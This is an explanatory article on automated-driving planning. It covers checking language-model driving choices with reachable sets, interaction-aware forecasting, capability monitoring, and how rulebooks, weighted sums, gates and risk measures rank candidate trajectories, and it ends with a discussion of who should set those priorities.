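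### Checking a language model's driving decisions

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses reachable sets to check driving decisions made by a language model, GPT-4o. The model receives a written description of the scene and returns three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane", in order of preference. Software translates each pair into temporal logic and computes which states the ego vehicle could reach while carrying out those actions and avoiding other road users. If no such state exists at some point in the planning period, the software rejects the pair and tries the next one. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe plan.

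In one example, the car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s and the user had told it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate and move into the right-hand lane. The reachable set was empty after 2.4 seconds because the predicted position of the vehicle ahead took up all the remaining space. Moving right at a steady speed also failed, but slowing down in the current lane passed.

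Lin and colleagues then compared several versions of their system with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver, on a simulated motorway. Each version drove 30 times in each of three traffic settings:

| Version | Runs without a collision | Average distance in completed runs | Time steps using the fail-safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | 95–117 m | Not applicable |
| Most likely forecasts | 83%, 73%, 83% | 94–114 m | 7% |
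| Most likely forecasts and traffic rules | 100%, 97%, 100% | 68–84 m | 25–26% |
| Reachable sets | 100% in all three | 86–114 m | 4–8% |
| Reachable sets and traffic rules | 100% in all three | 70–86 m | 26–27% |

The version that checked only against likely forecasts still had collisions, and in the first setting it crashed more often than DiLu. Checking against reachable sets prevented every collision and only slightly reduced the distance travelled. But without traffic rules in the check, this version braked abruptly, complying with the rule against unnecessary hard braking in only about half of the time steps.

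Each test run also lasted only six seconds. The versions with reachable sets looked 1.6 seconds ahead, while those with forecasts looked three seconds ahead, so the difference in results may not be entirely due to the kind of prediction.

The software overestimates where the ego vehicle can go. Such overestimates are cautious when they concern other drivers, but here the check might allow an action that the real car could not carry out. The fail-safe plan has to cover such cases.

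The check took 0.033 seconds on average, so it adds little delay. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to respond, during which a car at 10 m/s would travel 56 metres. A much smaller model running locally took 0.67 seconds.

### Why prediction cannot come first

A pedestrian at the kerb may be waiting only because the car is approaching at speed. If the car slows down, the pedestrian may take this as an invitation to cross. A planner that scores both "hold speed" and "slow down" against a single forecast will therefore use the wrong forecast for one of them.

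In dense traffic, a planner that ignores its influence on other drivers may never find a gap to merge into, because the gap would open only once the car began to move over. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. A planner that accounts for other drivers' reactions needs a forecast to choose a plan, but the forecast depends on the plan. To handle this, Mustafa and colleagues generate many candidate plans, group similar ones and predict the traffic's response to each group.

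In simulated merges into an adjacent lane, Mustafa and colleagues' planner succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 37.5% for a planner that predicted first and planned afterwards. The sample was small, and its size is unclear because they report 20 runs but the percentages fit 16 runs, not 20.

Predicting reactions can also make a planner overconfident. In merges from an on-ramp, three simpler planners that modelled reactions collided in 15% to 25% of runs, compared with 10% for the planner that predicted first, because they overestimated the chance that the approaching driver would give way. The full planner, which weighs several possible reactions and can edge forward to test whether the other driver will yield, had no collisions, but with only 20 runs its true collision rate could still be as high as 14%.

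Other road users' reactions to the ego vehicle matter much more in some scenes than in others. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, tested their planner with and without forecasts that depend on the ego vehicle's plan. Without them, its score out of 100 fell by 4.36 points in 30 lane-change scenarios but rose by 0.14 points in a broader set of difficult scenarios.

The planner built by Distelzweig and colleagues makes one forecast for each of five candidate manoeuvres and then adjusts each manoeuvre to improve its score. A penalty keeps the adjusted plan close to the original, on the assumption that other drivers will react to both in the same way. When the penalty was removed, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping enough time before a possible collision fell by more than 6 points. An evaluator who is told that a plan is safe should therefore ask whether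 the forecast was made for that plan or for the original manoeuvre.

Even a forecast for the right plan can mislead. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) considers a left turn at which waiting, creeping forward and accelerating would each change how others respond. It warns that feeding an action into a predictive model does not by itself establish what that action would cause. The trouble comes from the recordings used for training, as an invented set of 100 left turns shows:

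| | Turns | Human driver goes | Oncoming driver then gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming driver flashes headlights | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| No flash | 60 | 4 | 2 |

When the human driver went, the oncoming driver yielded in 38 of 40 cases (95%). A model that cannot detect the flash might learn that going makes oncoming drivers yield 95% of the time. But they would yield only 70% of the time to a car that went regardless of the flash, because all of the 40% who flash would yield but only half of the 60% who do not.

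*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes the general mistake of treating one's own action as evidence about what happened before it. The problem goes away if the model can observe the missing factor. Otherwise, correcting the forecast requires knowing what causes what, which recordings alone may not reveal.

Forecasts that depend on a plan usually assume that the car will carry it out. *Off The Beaten Sidewalk* (2020) predicts pedestrians' movements assuming that the car will not change its trajectory in response to them. This assumption is reasonable for comparing plans, but a car that replans several times a second will respond to pedestrians, so the predicted sequence may never occur in full.

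Reachable sets avoid much of this difficulty because they cover everything the pedestrian could do, including every reaction to the car. Lin and colleagues therefore use reachable sets to rule out collisions and forecasts of likely behaviour to represent interaction.

### What the vehicle can still do

The ego vehicle's alternatives also include driving more slowly, continuing in a degraded mode with fewer permitted manoeuvres, and making a safe stop. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues define the admissible actions as

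$$A_{\text{adm}} = A_{\text{env}} \cap A_{\text{int}}$$

where $A_{\text{env}}$ contains the actions that the surroundings allow and $A_{\text{int}}$ those that the vehicle's own condition allows. For example, a car that has lost its rear sensors may still be able to drive straight across a junction, but it should not change lanes.

A defect is less dangerous if the system can account for it. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) considers a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s². A human driver who expects stronger brakes could hit someone, whereas an ADS that has the correct limit can adjust its driving. At the kerb, its stopping distance would be 17.5 metres, so it could continue for 7.5 metres before braking, instead of 10. If it still calculated with 5 m/s² and braked after 10 metres, it would be travelling at about 4.5 m/s when it reached a pedestrian who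 had stepped out.

The system therefore needs a running estimate of its capabilities. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor that estimates how well the vehicle can perform tasks such as braking. The monitor combines measurements from the vehicle's components in a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities. Experts specified how the components affect one another, and Schubert and colleagues tried the monitor on data recorded from a real vehicle. They consider relying on experts useful early in development but doubt that expert intuition is a sufficient basis for releasing a safety-critical system.

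Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, instead trained a neural network to make the estimate, using simulations of a vehicle that can steer and drive each wheel separately. They simulated every combination of 222 road segments, 15 manoeuvres and 10 conditions of the steering and motors, 33,300 runs in all, and recorded how far the vehicle strayed sideways from its planned path. The network predicts a range for the largest deviation. They adjusted this range on separate runs so that it would contain the true value 90% of the time.

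The range contained the true value in 90.6% of test runs. A simpler version did equally well overall, at 90.8%, but the average hid a problem:

| | Straighter roads | Curvier roads |
|---|---|---|
| One adjustment for all roads | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| Separate adjustments | 90.5% | 90.8% |

With a single adjustment, the prediction was least reliable where steering matters most.

Reuter and colleagues also show how a planner could use the prediction. In their example, a car travelling at 50 km/h has to change lanes to avoid an obstacle, with 0.75 metres to spare on each side. With badly degraded steering, the predicted upper limit on the deviation is 0.45 metres for the gentlest lane change and 0.87 metres for the sharpest, so the planner rejects the sharpest. If it had to reject every lane change, the car would stop in its lane.

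A range that misses the true value one time in ten is only a rough guide to which manoeuvres to try. Reuter and colleagues have not validated it on a real vehicle, and it does not apply to conditions unlike those in the simulations. *EvoEye* (2026) raises a similar concern about monitors for automated driving in general, which developers typically build once from a fixed dataset that may leave blind spots. It proposes a monitor that keeps collecting informative test runs and learning from them.

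### Precautionary safety

Precautionary safety is a compromise between preparing for everything a pedestrian might do and relying on the most likely forecast. The system adapts its driving to how often a danger arises and how well the car could handle it. It can slow the car even when no pedestrian is in sight.

Krook and colleagues give an example with assumed figures. The car may hit a pedestrian at 10 to 20 km/h no more than once in 1,000,000 hours. On urban roads with traffic at 70 km/h, a pedestrian gets in the way once in 10,000 hours. If the car is driving at 60 km/h, 5% of these events end in an impact at 10 to 20 km/h, so the average time between such impacts is

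$$\frac{10{,}000}{0.05} = 200{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

This is five times as often as is acceptable. The car has to drive more slowly on those roads unless its developers can reduce the 5% to 1%.

To help developers reach such a target, Krook and colleagues propose dividing it among the parts of the system. They assume that the planner brakes as hard as possible whenever it would otherwise lose the ability to stop. Their other assumptions limit sensing errors, braking errors and pedestrians' speed. If a formal proof shows that no collision can happen while all the assumptions hold, the chance of a collision is no greater than the chance that at least one of them fails. Developers can then test the sensors and brakes separately. Krook and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model but do not carry out the proof, and they give no evidence for the assumption about pedestrians' speed.

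The figures for how often a danger arises are also uncertain, because they depend partly on the system itself. Warg and colleagues note that an ADS instructed to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort should very rarely need to brake much harder than 4 m/s², because it will plan further ahead. Statistics from human driving could therefore be wrong for an ADS, and a software update that changes its driving style could make its own statistics outdated. Gyllenhammar and colleagues say developers should keep collecting data in operation to confirm or reject such models. They also say more work is needed to extend precautionary safety to every relevant kind of loss and to determine whether it can handle the full complexity of an ADS.

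## Scoring and ranking alternative futures

A planner uses predictions to work out which rules each candidate trajectory would break, and by how much. Often every candidate would break at least one rule. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from real roads. When a scooter rider fell into the road in front of a Waymo car in Austin, the car swerved into the next lane and came close to entering oncoming traffic. A Tesla moved into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Both cars left their lanes, but avoiding a person is a much better reason to do so than avoiding a puddle. A planner therefore needs a way to compare violations of different rules, and anyone who checks its choice needs to know how it compares them.

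### Weighted sums

Suppose the ego vehicle catches up with a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line. It should leave at least 1.5 metres when passing, stay on its own side of the line and avoid needless delay. The planner has three candidates, with these violation scores:

| Plan | Clearance deficit (m) | Time over the line (s) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 20 |
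| Squeeze past | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The most common method multiplies each violation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$J(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(\tau)$$

Here $r_i(\tau)$ is how badly trajectory $\tau$ breaks rule $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that rule, and the trajectory with the lowest total ranks first. Suppose the weights are 10 per metre of missing clearance, 1 per second over the line and 0.2 per second of delay. Staying behind then scores 4, squeezing past scores 8 and crossing the line scores 3.2, so the car crosses the line.

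The weights determine how delay trades off against clearance: here, ten seconds of delay count as much as passing the cyclist 20 centimetres closer. If oncoming traffic rules out crossing the line and the car would otherwise be stuck for more than 40 seconds, squeezing past the cyclist ranks best. An engineer who chose the weight of 0.2 to prevent needless delay may not have considered that case.

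A small change in a weight can also reverse the choice. If the weight on delay drops from 0.2 to 0.15, staying behind has a penalty of 3 and crossing has a penalty of 3.15, so the car stays behind. Halder and colleagues note that suitable weights vary widely between scenarios, that people easily misinterpret them, and that engineers often have to rescale the violations before the weights make sense.

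A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose the car could wait for a wider stretch of road and then pass, with 2 seconds over the line and 10 seconds of delay. Neither staying behind nor crossing at once is better on both measures. This plan scores better than staying behind only if a second over the line has less than 5 times the weight of a second of delay, and better than crossing at once only if it has more than 9 times the weight. No weights satisfy both conditions, so a weighted sum will never choose this plan, although a sensible driver might.

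### Gates

Some scoring functions treat the most important rules as gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the rest of the score, so breaking a hard rule pulls the whole score towards zero:

$$s(\tau) = \prod_j g_j(\tau) \times \frac{\sum_i w_i\, q_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each $g_j$ is a gate and each $q_i$ is a quality between 0 and 1, where higher is better. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) compare their planner with another they built that uses a score of this kind. The score is modelled on the one in nuPlan, a driving benchmark, and multiplies a weighted combination of progress, comfort and speed-limit compliance by gates for collisions and for leaving the road.

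For the cyclist, the gate could be 1 if the car leaves 1.5 metres and 0 otherwise. Suppose the quality for staying on the correct side falls from 1 to 0 over ten seconds spent across the line, the quality for delay falls from 1 to 0 over forty seconds, and both have equal weight. Staying behind scores 0.75, crossing the line scores 0.84 and squeezing past scores 0. The car still crosses the line, as it did with the weighted sum, but a longer delay can no longer make squeezing past the best plan.

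This protection scores small and large violations the same. A plan that leaves the cyclist one centimetre too little room scores zero, just like a plan that is 80 centimetres short. If every candidate fails a gate, they all score zero and the planner has no basis for choosing. But when a collision is unavoidable, the planner should still choose an impact at 2 m/s over one at 10 m/s.

Designers can avoid such ties with a partial gate, but then other benefits can outweigh the rule again. With a gate of 0.6 for insufficient clearance, squeezing past would score 0.6, which is higher than the score for staying behind if the delay is longer than 32 seconds.

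### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the planner compares plans on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if the plans tie. This is a lexicographic order.

Suppose the planner compares plans on clearance first, then on the line rule, then on delay. It rejects squeezing past, which leaves the least clearance. The other two plans tie on clearance, and staying behind does better on the line rule, so the car stays behind and the planner never compares delays. Given the same facts, the weighted sum and the gated score both ranked crossing the line first.

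Very large weights do not, in general, give the same result as strict priority. Halder and colleagues explain that no single score can generally reproduce a lexicographic order. Even with a weight of 10,000 per metre of clearance, a missing millimetre adds only 10 to the penalty, the same as 50 seconds of delay. Strict priority would not accept the missing millimetre, however long the delay it avoided.

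Equivalent weights do exist when each rule is counted only as satisfied or violated. Chang and colleagues' error value gives each rule a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules below it. In the cyclist example, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. Staying behind breaks only the delay rule and scores 1, while crossing scores 3 and squeezing past scores 4. Breaking a higher rule always outweighs breaking all the rules below it, but the score no longer measures how badly the car broke any of them.

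Halder and colleagues keep some information about severity by rounding each violation to a limited number of steps and packing the results into one number. In a simplified decimal version, clearance could be in tenths of a metre and the times in whole seconds, with two digits for each rule:

| Plan | Clearance | Line | Delay | Packed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 00 | 00 | 20 | 20 |
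| Cross the line | 00 | 03 | 01 | 301 |
| Squeeze past | 08 | 00 | 00 | 80,000 |

Ordinary optimisation software, which can minimise only one number, will then find the plan that ranks first under strict priority, apart from differences lost in the rounding.

The main drawback of strict priority is that even a tiny violation of a higher-ranked rule outweighs any benefit under a lower-ranked one. If staying in lane ranks above avoiding delay, the car would follow a cyclist for 20 minutes rather than spend one second over the line. Designers can soften a rule with a threshold below which a violation counts as zero. If the threshold allows three seconds over the line, a crossing that brief scores the same on the lane rule as staying behind the cyclist, so the car crosses to reduce the delay.

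### Rulebooks

Strict priority requires a ranking for every pair of rules, and a weighted sum requires weights that set how much each rule counts relative to the others. A rulebook, a structure that Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, can leave some pairs unranked. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) says that one rule may have priority over another, the two may have equal rank, or they may be incomparable. The paper's example of an incomparable pair is the safety of property and the safety of animals.

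The definition of "at least as good as" has to work for all of these cases. Plan $x$ is at least as good as plan $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

where $r' > r$ means that $r'$ has strictly higher priority. In other words, wherever $x$ does worse than $y$, it must do better on some more important rule. Plan $x$ is strictly better if it is at least as good as $y$ but $y$ is not at least as good as $x$. A plan is optimal if no other plan is strictly better.

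Suppose clearance outranks both other rules, while the line and delay rules are unranked. The comparisons are:

| Comparison | Where each plan does worse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind or squeeze past | Staying is worse on delay, squeezing is worse on clearance | Staying is strictly better, because clearance outranks delay |
| Cross the line or squeeze past | Crossing is worse on line and delay, squeezing is worse on clearance | Crossing is strictly better, because clearance outranks both |
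| Stay behind or cross the line | Staying is worse on delay, crossing is worse on the line | Incomparable, because the plans tie on clearance, the only higher rule |

The rulebook rules out squeezing past and leaves two optimal plans. This may accurately reflect what the rulebook's author was willing to decide, but the car still has to follow one of them.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) solves this by extending the partial ranking to a complete one. This is always possible without contradicting any preference in the original rulebook, and the best plan under the complete ranking is also optimal under the original. In the cyclist example, the car stays behind the cyclist if the rule against crossing the line ranks above the rule against delay, and crosses the line if the order is reversed. Both orders are consistent with the rulebook, so whoever completes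 the ranking decides which of the two the car does.

Giving the two rules equal rank does not decide between the options either, because under the definition only a strictly higher rule can make up for a worse result. Someone has to combine the equal rules into one. In a motorway example, Wongpiromsarn uses the larger of the violations for the cars in front and behind, but a weighted sum for two kinds of passenger discomfort. If the cyclist example added seconds over the line to seconds of delay, crossing would be preferred because its total would be lower, at 4 against 20.

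A single score can also hide that a rulebook leaves a choice open. When the line and delay rules are not ranked against each other, Chang and colleagues' error value gives the three rules weights of 4, 1 and 1. Staying behind scores 1 and crossing scores 2, only because crossing breaks two rules, one of them by a single second. The lower score makes staying look better, although the rulebook ranks neither option above the other.

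Rulebooks guarantee that preferences are never circular, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Wongpiromsarn also proves that if another plan beats the optimal one on some rule, it must do worse on a rule that is not lower in priority. Developers can use this to explain a choice. If a passenger asks why the car spent 20 seconds behind the cyclist, the developer can answer that one faster plan would have passed too close and the other would have crossed the line.

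### Uncertain violations

The cyclist example assumes that each plan has one known outcome. If a plan could lead to several futures, its violation of a rule is a random quantity, and the planner has to summarise it before comparing plans. In a risk-aware rulebook, Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a risk measure $\rho$, which turns the possible violations into one number, and a threshold $\gamma$. The planner then compares only the excess:

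$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\; 0\}$$

Here $r_\tau$ is the uncertain violation under plan $\tau$. Plans at or below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, so their ranking relative to each other can depend on less important rules. The definition of "at least as good as" stays the same.

Suppose plan X has a violation of 1 with probability 0.2, plan Y has a violation of 8 with probability 0.02, and otherwise both comply. Four common risk measures give these results:

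| Risk measure | What it measures | Plan X | Plan Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The average violation | 0.2 | 0.16 | Y |
| Value at risk, 90% | The smallest level that the violation stays within at least 90% of the time | 1 | 0 | Y |
| Conditional value at risk, 90% | The average violation in the worst 10% of cases | 1 | 1.6 | X |
| Worst case | The largest possible violation | 1 | 8 | X |

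Value at risk at 90% misses plan Y's serious violation entirely, because it happens only 2% of the time. Conditional value at risk includes it. For plan Y, the worst 10% of cases consist of 2% with a violation of 8 and 8% with none, so the average is $0.16/0.1 = 1.6$. The general formula, for a violation $f$ and a level $\alpha$, is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(f) = \inf_{\beta}\left\{\beta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(f-\beta, 0)\big]\right\}$$

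Many authors use a shorter definition, the average of all violations above the value at risk. This works for smooth distributions, but for plan Y it would give 8 instead of 1.6.

The level matters as much as the measure. Ranked by conditional value at risk, plan Y is better at any level below 84% and plan X is better at any level above it. The threshold can also make this ranking irrelevant. At the 90% level, only X meets a threshold of 1, but both plans meet a threshold of 1.6, and the choice between them then depends on the next rule.

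Wongpiromsarn gives an example where these settings change what the car does. A car is travelling at 15 m/s, and a group of people is walking along the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that someone will enter the road whatever the car does, a further 0.9% chance if the car slows at all, and another 1% chance if it brakes harder than 3 m/s². The size of a collision-rule violation is the square of the speed at impact.

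| Plan | Chance of collision | Violation in a collision | Expected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake to a stop, at 4.5 m/s² | 0 | – | 0 |
| Hold speed and move over by 1 m | 0 | – | 0 |

Slowing gently would make a collision less severe but ten times as likely.

The collision rule comes first, followed by lane keeping. Traffic flow and comfort come last and are unranked. With this order fixed, any of the four plans can win, depending on the developer's risk measure and thresholds. If the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision (value at risk at 99.9% with a threshold of zero), holding speed wins because it breaks no other rule. Otherwise, the car moves over if the lane rule's threshold allows a deviation of one metre, and brakes to a stop if it doesn't. Slowing gently can also win, for example if the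 developer looks at the worst case, accepts a violation of up to 200 and does not allow the car to move over.

The example also shows that a ranking depends on which rules someone thought to include. Moving over receives almost no penalty because no rule covers oncoming vehicles. Wongpiromsarn says the example was inspired by an incident in Romania, in which a Tesla avoided a person who had fallen onto the road by swerving into the opposite lane, where it collided with an oncoming car.

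Wongpiromsarn's later work on control tests a risk-aware rulebook on a simulated motorway merge. The ego vehicle has to move into a gap between two cars whose drivers may respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, then not forcing the car behind to brake hard, then headway, then comfort. The method scores collisions by the average over the worst 5% of 200 simulated responses, and braking and headway by the average over the worst 10%.

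The starting plan would have made the car behind brake 0.28 m/s² harder than the threshold allowed. The search found a plan that met the first three rules and reduced discomfort from 0.6 to 0.4. It reached this plan within 22 milliseconds, excluding the time spent simulating the other drivers. The whole 50-millisecond search made about 370 calls to the simulator. The method can also calculate how far its plan might be from the best one, but this figure is guaranteed only if there is a known limit on how quickly risk changes between plans. In the merge, Wongpiromsarn estimated this limit from samples and added a margin.

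A threshold can greatly change a rule's meaning. The headway rule requires a gap of three seconds, but its threshold allows an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst tenth of cases, so an average gap of about one second in those cases would pass.

### Comparisons with human preferences

Chang and colleagues tested whether a ranking of rules can match people's judgements of driving. They formalised 19 rules and, because these had more than $10^{35}$ possible orderings, sorted them into seven groups. For the test, they ranked safety-critical rules first, followed by staying on the correct part of the road, safety-enhancing rules (such as clearance), predictability to others, and precautionary measures. They left out progress and comfort because of limitations in the data.

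The data came from Reasonable Crowd, a public collection of 92 driving scenarios. Each scenario has several possible trajectories, and annotators had said which they preferred in each pair. Chang and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the overall human preference for each pair and checked how often the rulebook agreed:

| Method | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| Rulebook with the original thresholds | 80.9% |
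| Rulebook with thresholds tuned on the data | 81.8% |
| Earlier rulebook combined with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |

These figures varied by about 2 to 3 percentage points between runs, so the test does not establish which method is best. But it shows that an order written by hand, without these data, can do about as well as models trained on them. Disagreement among the annotators also limits how well any method can match their preferences. The median annotator matched the overall preference only about 84% of the time.

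When Chang and colleagues chose a separate order for each scenario, agreement rose to 86%. They take this as evidence that people's priorities depend on context. Some of the gain probably comes from testing each order on the same judgements used to choose it. With safety fixed at the top, the other four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and the best of these for each scenario will usually fit better than a single order for all scenarios, even if context makes no difference.

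In one of their examples, which is more persuasive than the overall figure, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The standard rulebook ranks changing lanes above holding course because it gives the pedestrians more room, but most annotators preferred holding course because the pedestrians had caused the lack of clearance. As with the following distance after a cut-in, the score did not account for who was responsible.

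The exact wording of a rule can matter too. When Chang and colleagues changed how they decided which vehicles count as being in front or to the side, agreement with people rose only from 81.0% to 81.6%, but a different rule decided the result in 251 comparisons. Two versions of a rulebook can therefore match people's choices about equally well, but for different reasons.

They also used the rulebook to score two simple driving agents in simulation, on 200 ordinary scenarios and 27 based on collision reports. In the collision-based scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, a planner with hand-written rules broke at least one rule in the rulebook in 99.3% of runs, and a trained agent did so in 96.5%. But the planner's average error value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the trained agent, so the planner was breaking more rules or more important ones.

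*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much smaller survey. It showed 21 people seven pairs of trajectories, drawn from above on maps made from real sensor data. The other road users on the maps did not move. A program ranked the same trajectories, first by collisions and driving on walkways, then by how close they ended to the target, and finally by length. The program's ranking agreed with 124 of the 146 votes (84.9%).

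Everyone rejected the trajectory that hit a car and the one that went over a walkway, but 7 of the 20 people who answered the question about a cyclist chose the trajectory that led to a collision. Pohl and colleagues suspect that the cyclist was hard to see in the drawing. This is more plausible than indifference to cyclists, since 20 of 21 people avoided hitting a pedestrian.

The survey cannot show that people put safety first. Whenever one trajectory in any of the seven pairs was safer, both ended equally close to the target or there was no target. Pohl and colleagues found that ranking distance to the target above safety gave the same 84.9% agreement as ranking safety first.

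The survey also does not show that people think in strict priorities instead of weighted sums. An equally weighted sum agreed with only 65.1% of votes because it produced ties in four of the seven pairs, and each tie counted as half right. In every pair, each criterion either favoured one trajectory or was tied, so weights of 4, 2 and 1 would have given the same choices as the strict order. A survey would need pairs that set a small safety violation against a large delay, like the cyclist example, to tell the two apart.

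### A rulebook planner in real time

A planner has to rank plans many times a second, which leaves little time to work through a long list of rules one by one. In July 2026, Hajieghrary and colleagues, most of whom work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, presented a planner that approximates a rulebook with a single optimisation. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers and adds a penalty for each violation. The penalty is the square of the violation multiplied by the weight of its tier:

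| Tier | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, road edge | 100,000,000 |
| Regulation | Speed limit, red lights, route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | Hard braking, sudden changes in acceleration | 100 |
| Efficiency | Headway | 1 |

As Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge, this favours the higher tiers without guaranteeing strict priority. Exceeding the speed limit by 1 m/s adds a penalty of 100,000, the same as going about 3 centimetres beyond the road-edge limit. The planner would therefore go a centimetre over that limit to avoid speeding by 1 m/s. Because the penalty grows with the square of the violation, very small violations add almost no penalty, even in the safety tier.

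The planner looks three seconds ahead and makes a new plan ten times a second. On a workstation, with computing time limited to 90 milliseconds, each calculation took a median of 28 milliseconds and at most 104. About 12% of calculations reached the limit, and when that happened the planner used the best answer found so far. Without the limit, the slowest calculation took 5.7 seconds.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on 150 scenarios from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. A separate program with 25 rules compared it with a replay of what the original driver did, and with two other planners. The figures below are average compliance:

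| Driver | 16 safety and regulatory rules | 2 rules on matching the recorded drive |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the original driver | 93.7% | 100% |
| Tiered planner | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Planner with a gated score | 91.5% | 67.9% |
| Simple reactive planner | 91.8% | 33.0% |

The replay scores 100% in the last column by definition, regardless of driving quality. Hajieghrary and colleagues argue that a benchmark should report such rules separately, because a planner that takes another equally good path loses points. When they averaged all 25 rules, the tiered planner did worse than the human driver in 44 scenarios and better in 32. When they averaged only the 16 safety and regulatory rules, it did worse in 30 and better in 34.

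The gated planner left the road in 26% of scenarios, but Hajieghrary and colleagues attribute this to the simplified route they gave it, so the comparison does not show that tiers are better than gates.

The near-tie with the human driver also hides differences on individual rules. The tiered planner complied less often with the rules on keeping off surfaces not meant for driving (by 2.9 percentage points) and on speed limits (by 2.3), but more often with the rule on following distance (by 2.6). The evaluation program ranks keeping off those surfaces well above following distance. An unweighted average lets the gain on following distance offset the loss on the higher-ranked rule, which a rulebook is supposed to prevent.

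There is some evidence that the order of the tiers helps. Average compliance with the 16 rules was 0.04 percentage points below the human driver's for the tiered version, 0.91 points below with the same moderate weight on every tier, and 1.03 points below with the highest weight on every tier. The differences are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the tiered version runs from 1.07 points below the human driver to 0.52 points above.

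The planner also records how far each plan departs from each rule, so an engineer can check where it relaxed them. It relaxed the rule on staying near the route in about 17% of time steps, the road-edge rule in 4.9%, the collision buffer in 2.5% and the speed limit in 1.6%. It relaxed the collision buffer more often than the speed limit, even though the buffer has a higher tier. The need to relax each rule may not have arisen equally often, so these percentages alone cannot show whether the priorities worked.

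### Who should set the priorities

Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write a rulebook for judging completed drives, and a developer could then add a risk measure and a threshold to each rule for planning. This would leave the developer with a lot of power. In the example with the pedestrians on the pavement, the risk measure and thresholds determined whether the car held its speed or stopped, even though the order of the rules never changed. If a public body wants to decide how much risk pedestrians should bear, it has to set the risk measure and thresholds, or at least approve them.

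The score also depends on how a violation is defined. Hajieghrary and colleagues' evaluation program requires more room for a cyclist as speed increases, reaching 2.5 metres at 10 m/s. Under that rule, passing with a gap of 0.7 metres would be a violation of 1.8 metres instead of 0.8, and would add 18 to the weighted sum instead of 8.

Surveys could help to set priorities, and they would at least show where a developer's choices differ from what most people want. But popular driving is not always lawful or fair. Wongpiromsarn mentions a motorway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. Those drivers might well rank keeping up with traffic above obeying the speed limit. Cyclists are also a minority on most roads, and people in cars would gain from a smaller passing distance while cyclists would bear the risk.

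A more ambitious proposal is for society to write the objective. In *Orthogonality-Based Disentanglement of Responsibilities for Ethical Intelligent Systems* (2019), Nadisha-Marie Aliman, Leon Kester and colleagues call such an objective an ethical goal function. It states human values explicitly and quantitatively for an intelligent system to follow. They separate responsibility for the system's values from responsibility for its ability to solve problems. For automated driving, a legislature or another public body could set the goal function, and manufacturers would have to build vehicles that pursue it reliably. The public body would decide, for example, whether saving 19 seconds justifies spending three seconds over the line.

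The attraction is that the trade-offs would be public and the same for every manufacturer, so no company could gain an advantage by quietly accepting smaller gaps around cyclists in return for shorter journeys.

But a legislature would have to put numbers on choices that politicians usually prefer to leave vague, and people disagree about those choices. A goal function can also leave out something important, such as oncoming vehicles, and it cannot correct the error if a car misjudges where the cyclist is going.

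A rulebook would make the proposal easier to carry out, because a public body could rank only the rules on which there is broad agreement. The body might rank the cyclist's clearance above the rules on the centre line and journey time, set the minimum distance and the acceptable risk, and leave the order of the other two open. Manufacturers would then have to publish how they completed the ranking. Two makes of car might behave differently behind the same cyclist, but neither would be allowed to pass too close.

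Any public ranking would also need rules for when it may change. Chang and colleagues suggest that an ambulance on duty could put progress above the rules on road position, and that a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. Both seem sensible. But a manufacturer free to define such exceptions could undo the public ranking, for instance by classing ordinary city traffic as a special case that allows a smaller passing distance.

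## What intention means for a driving system

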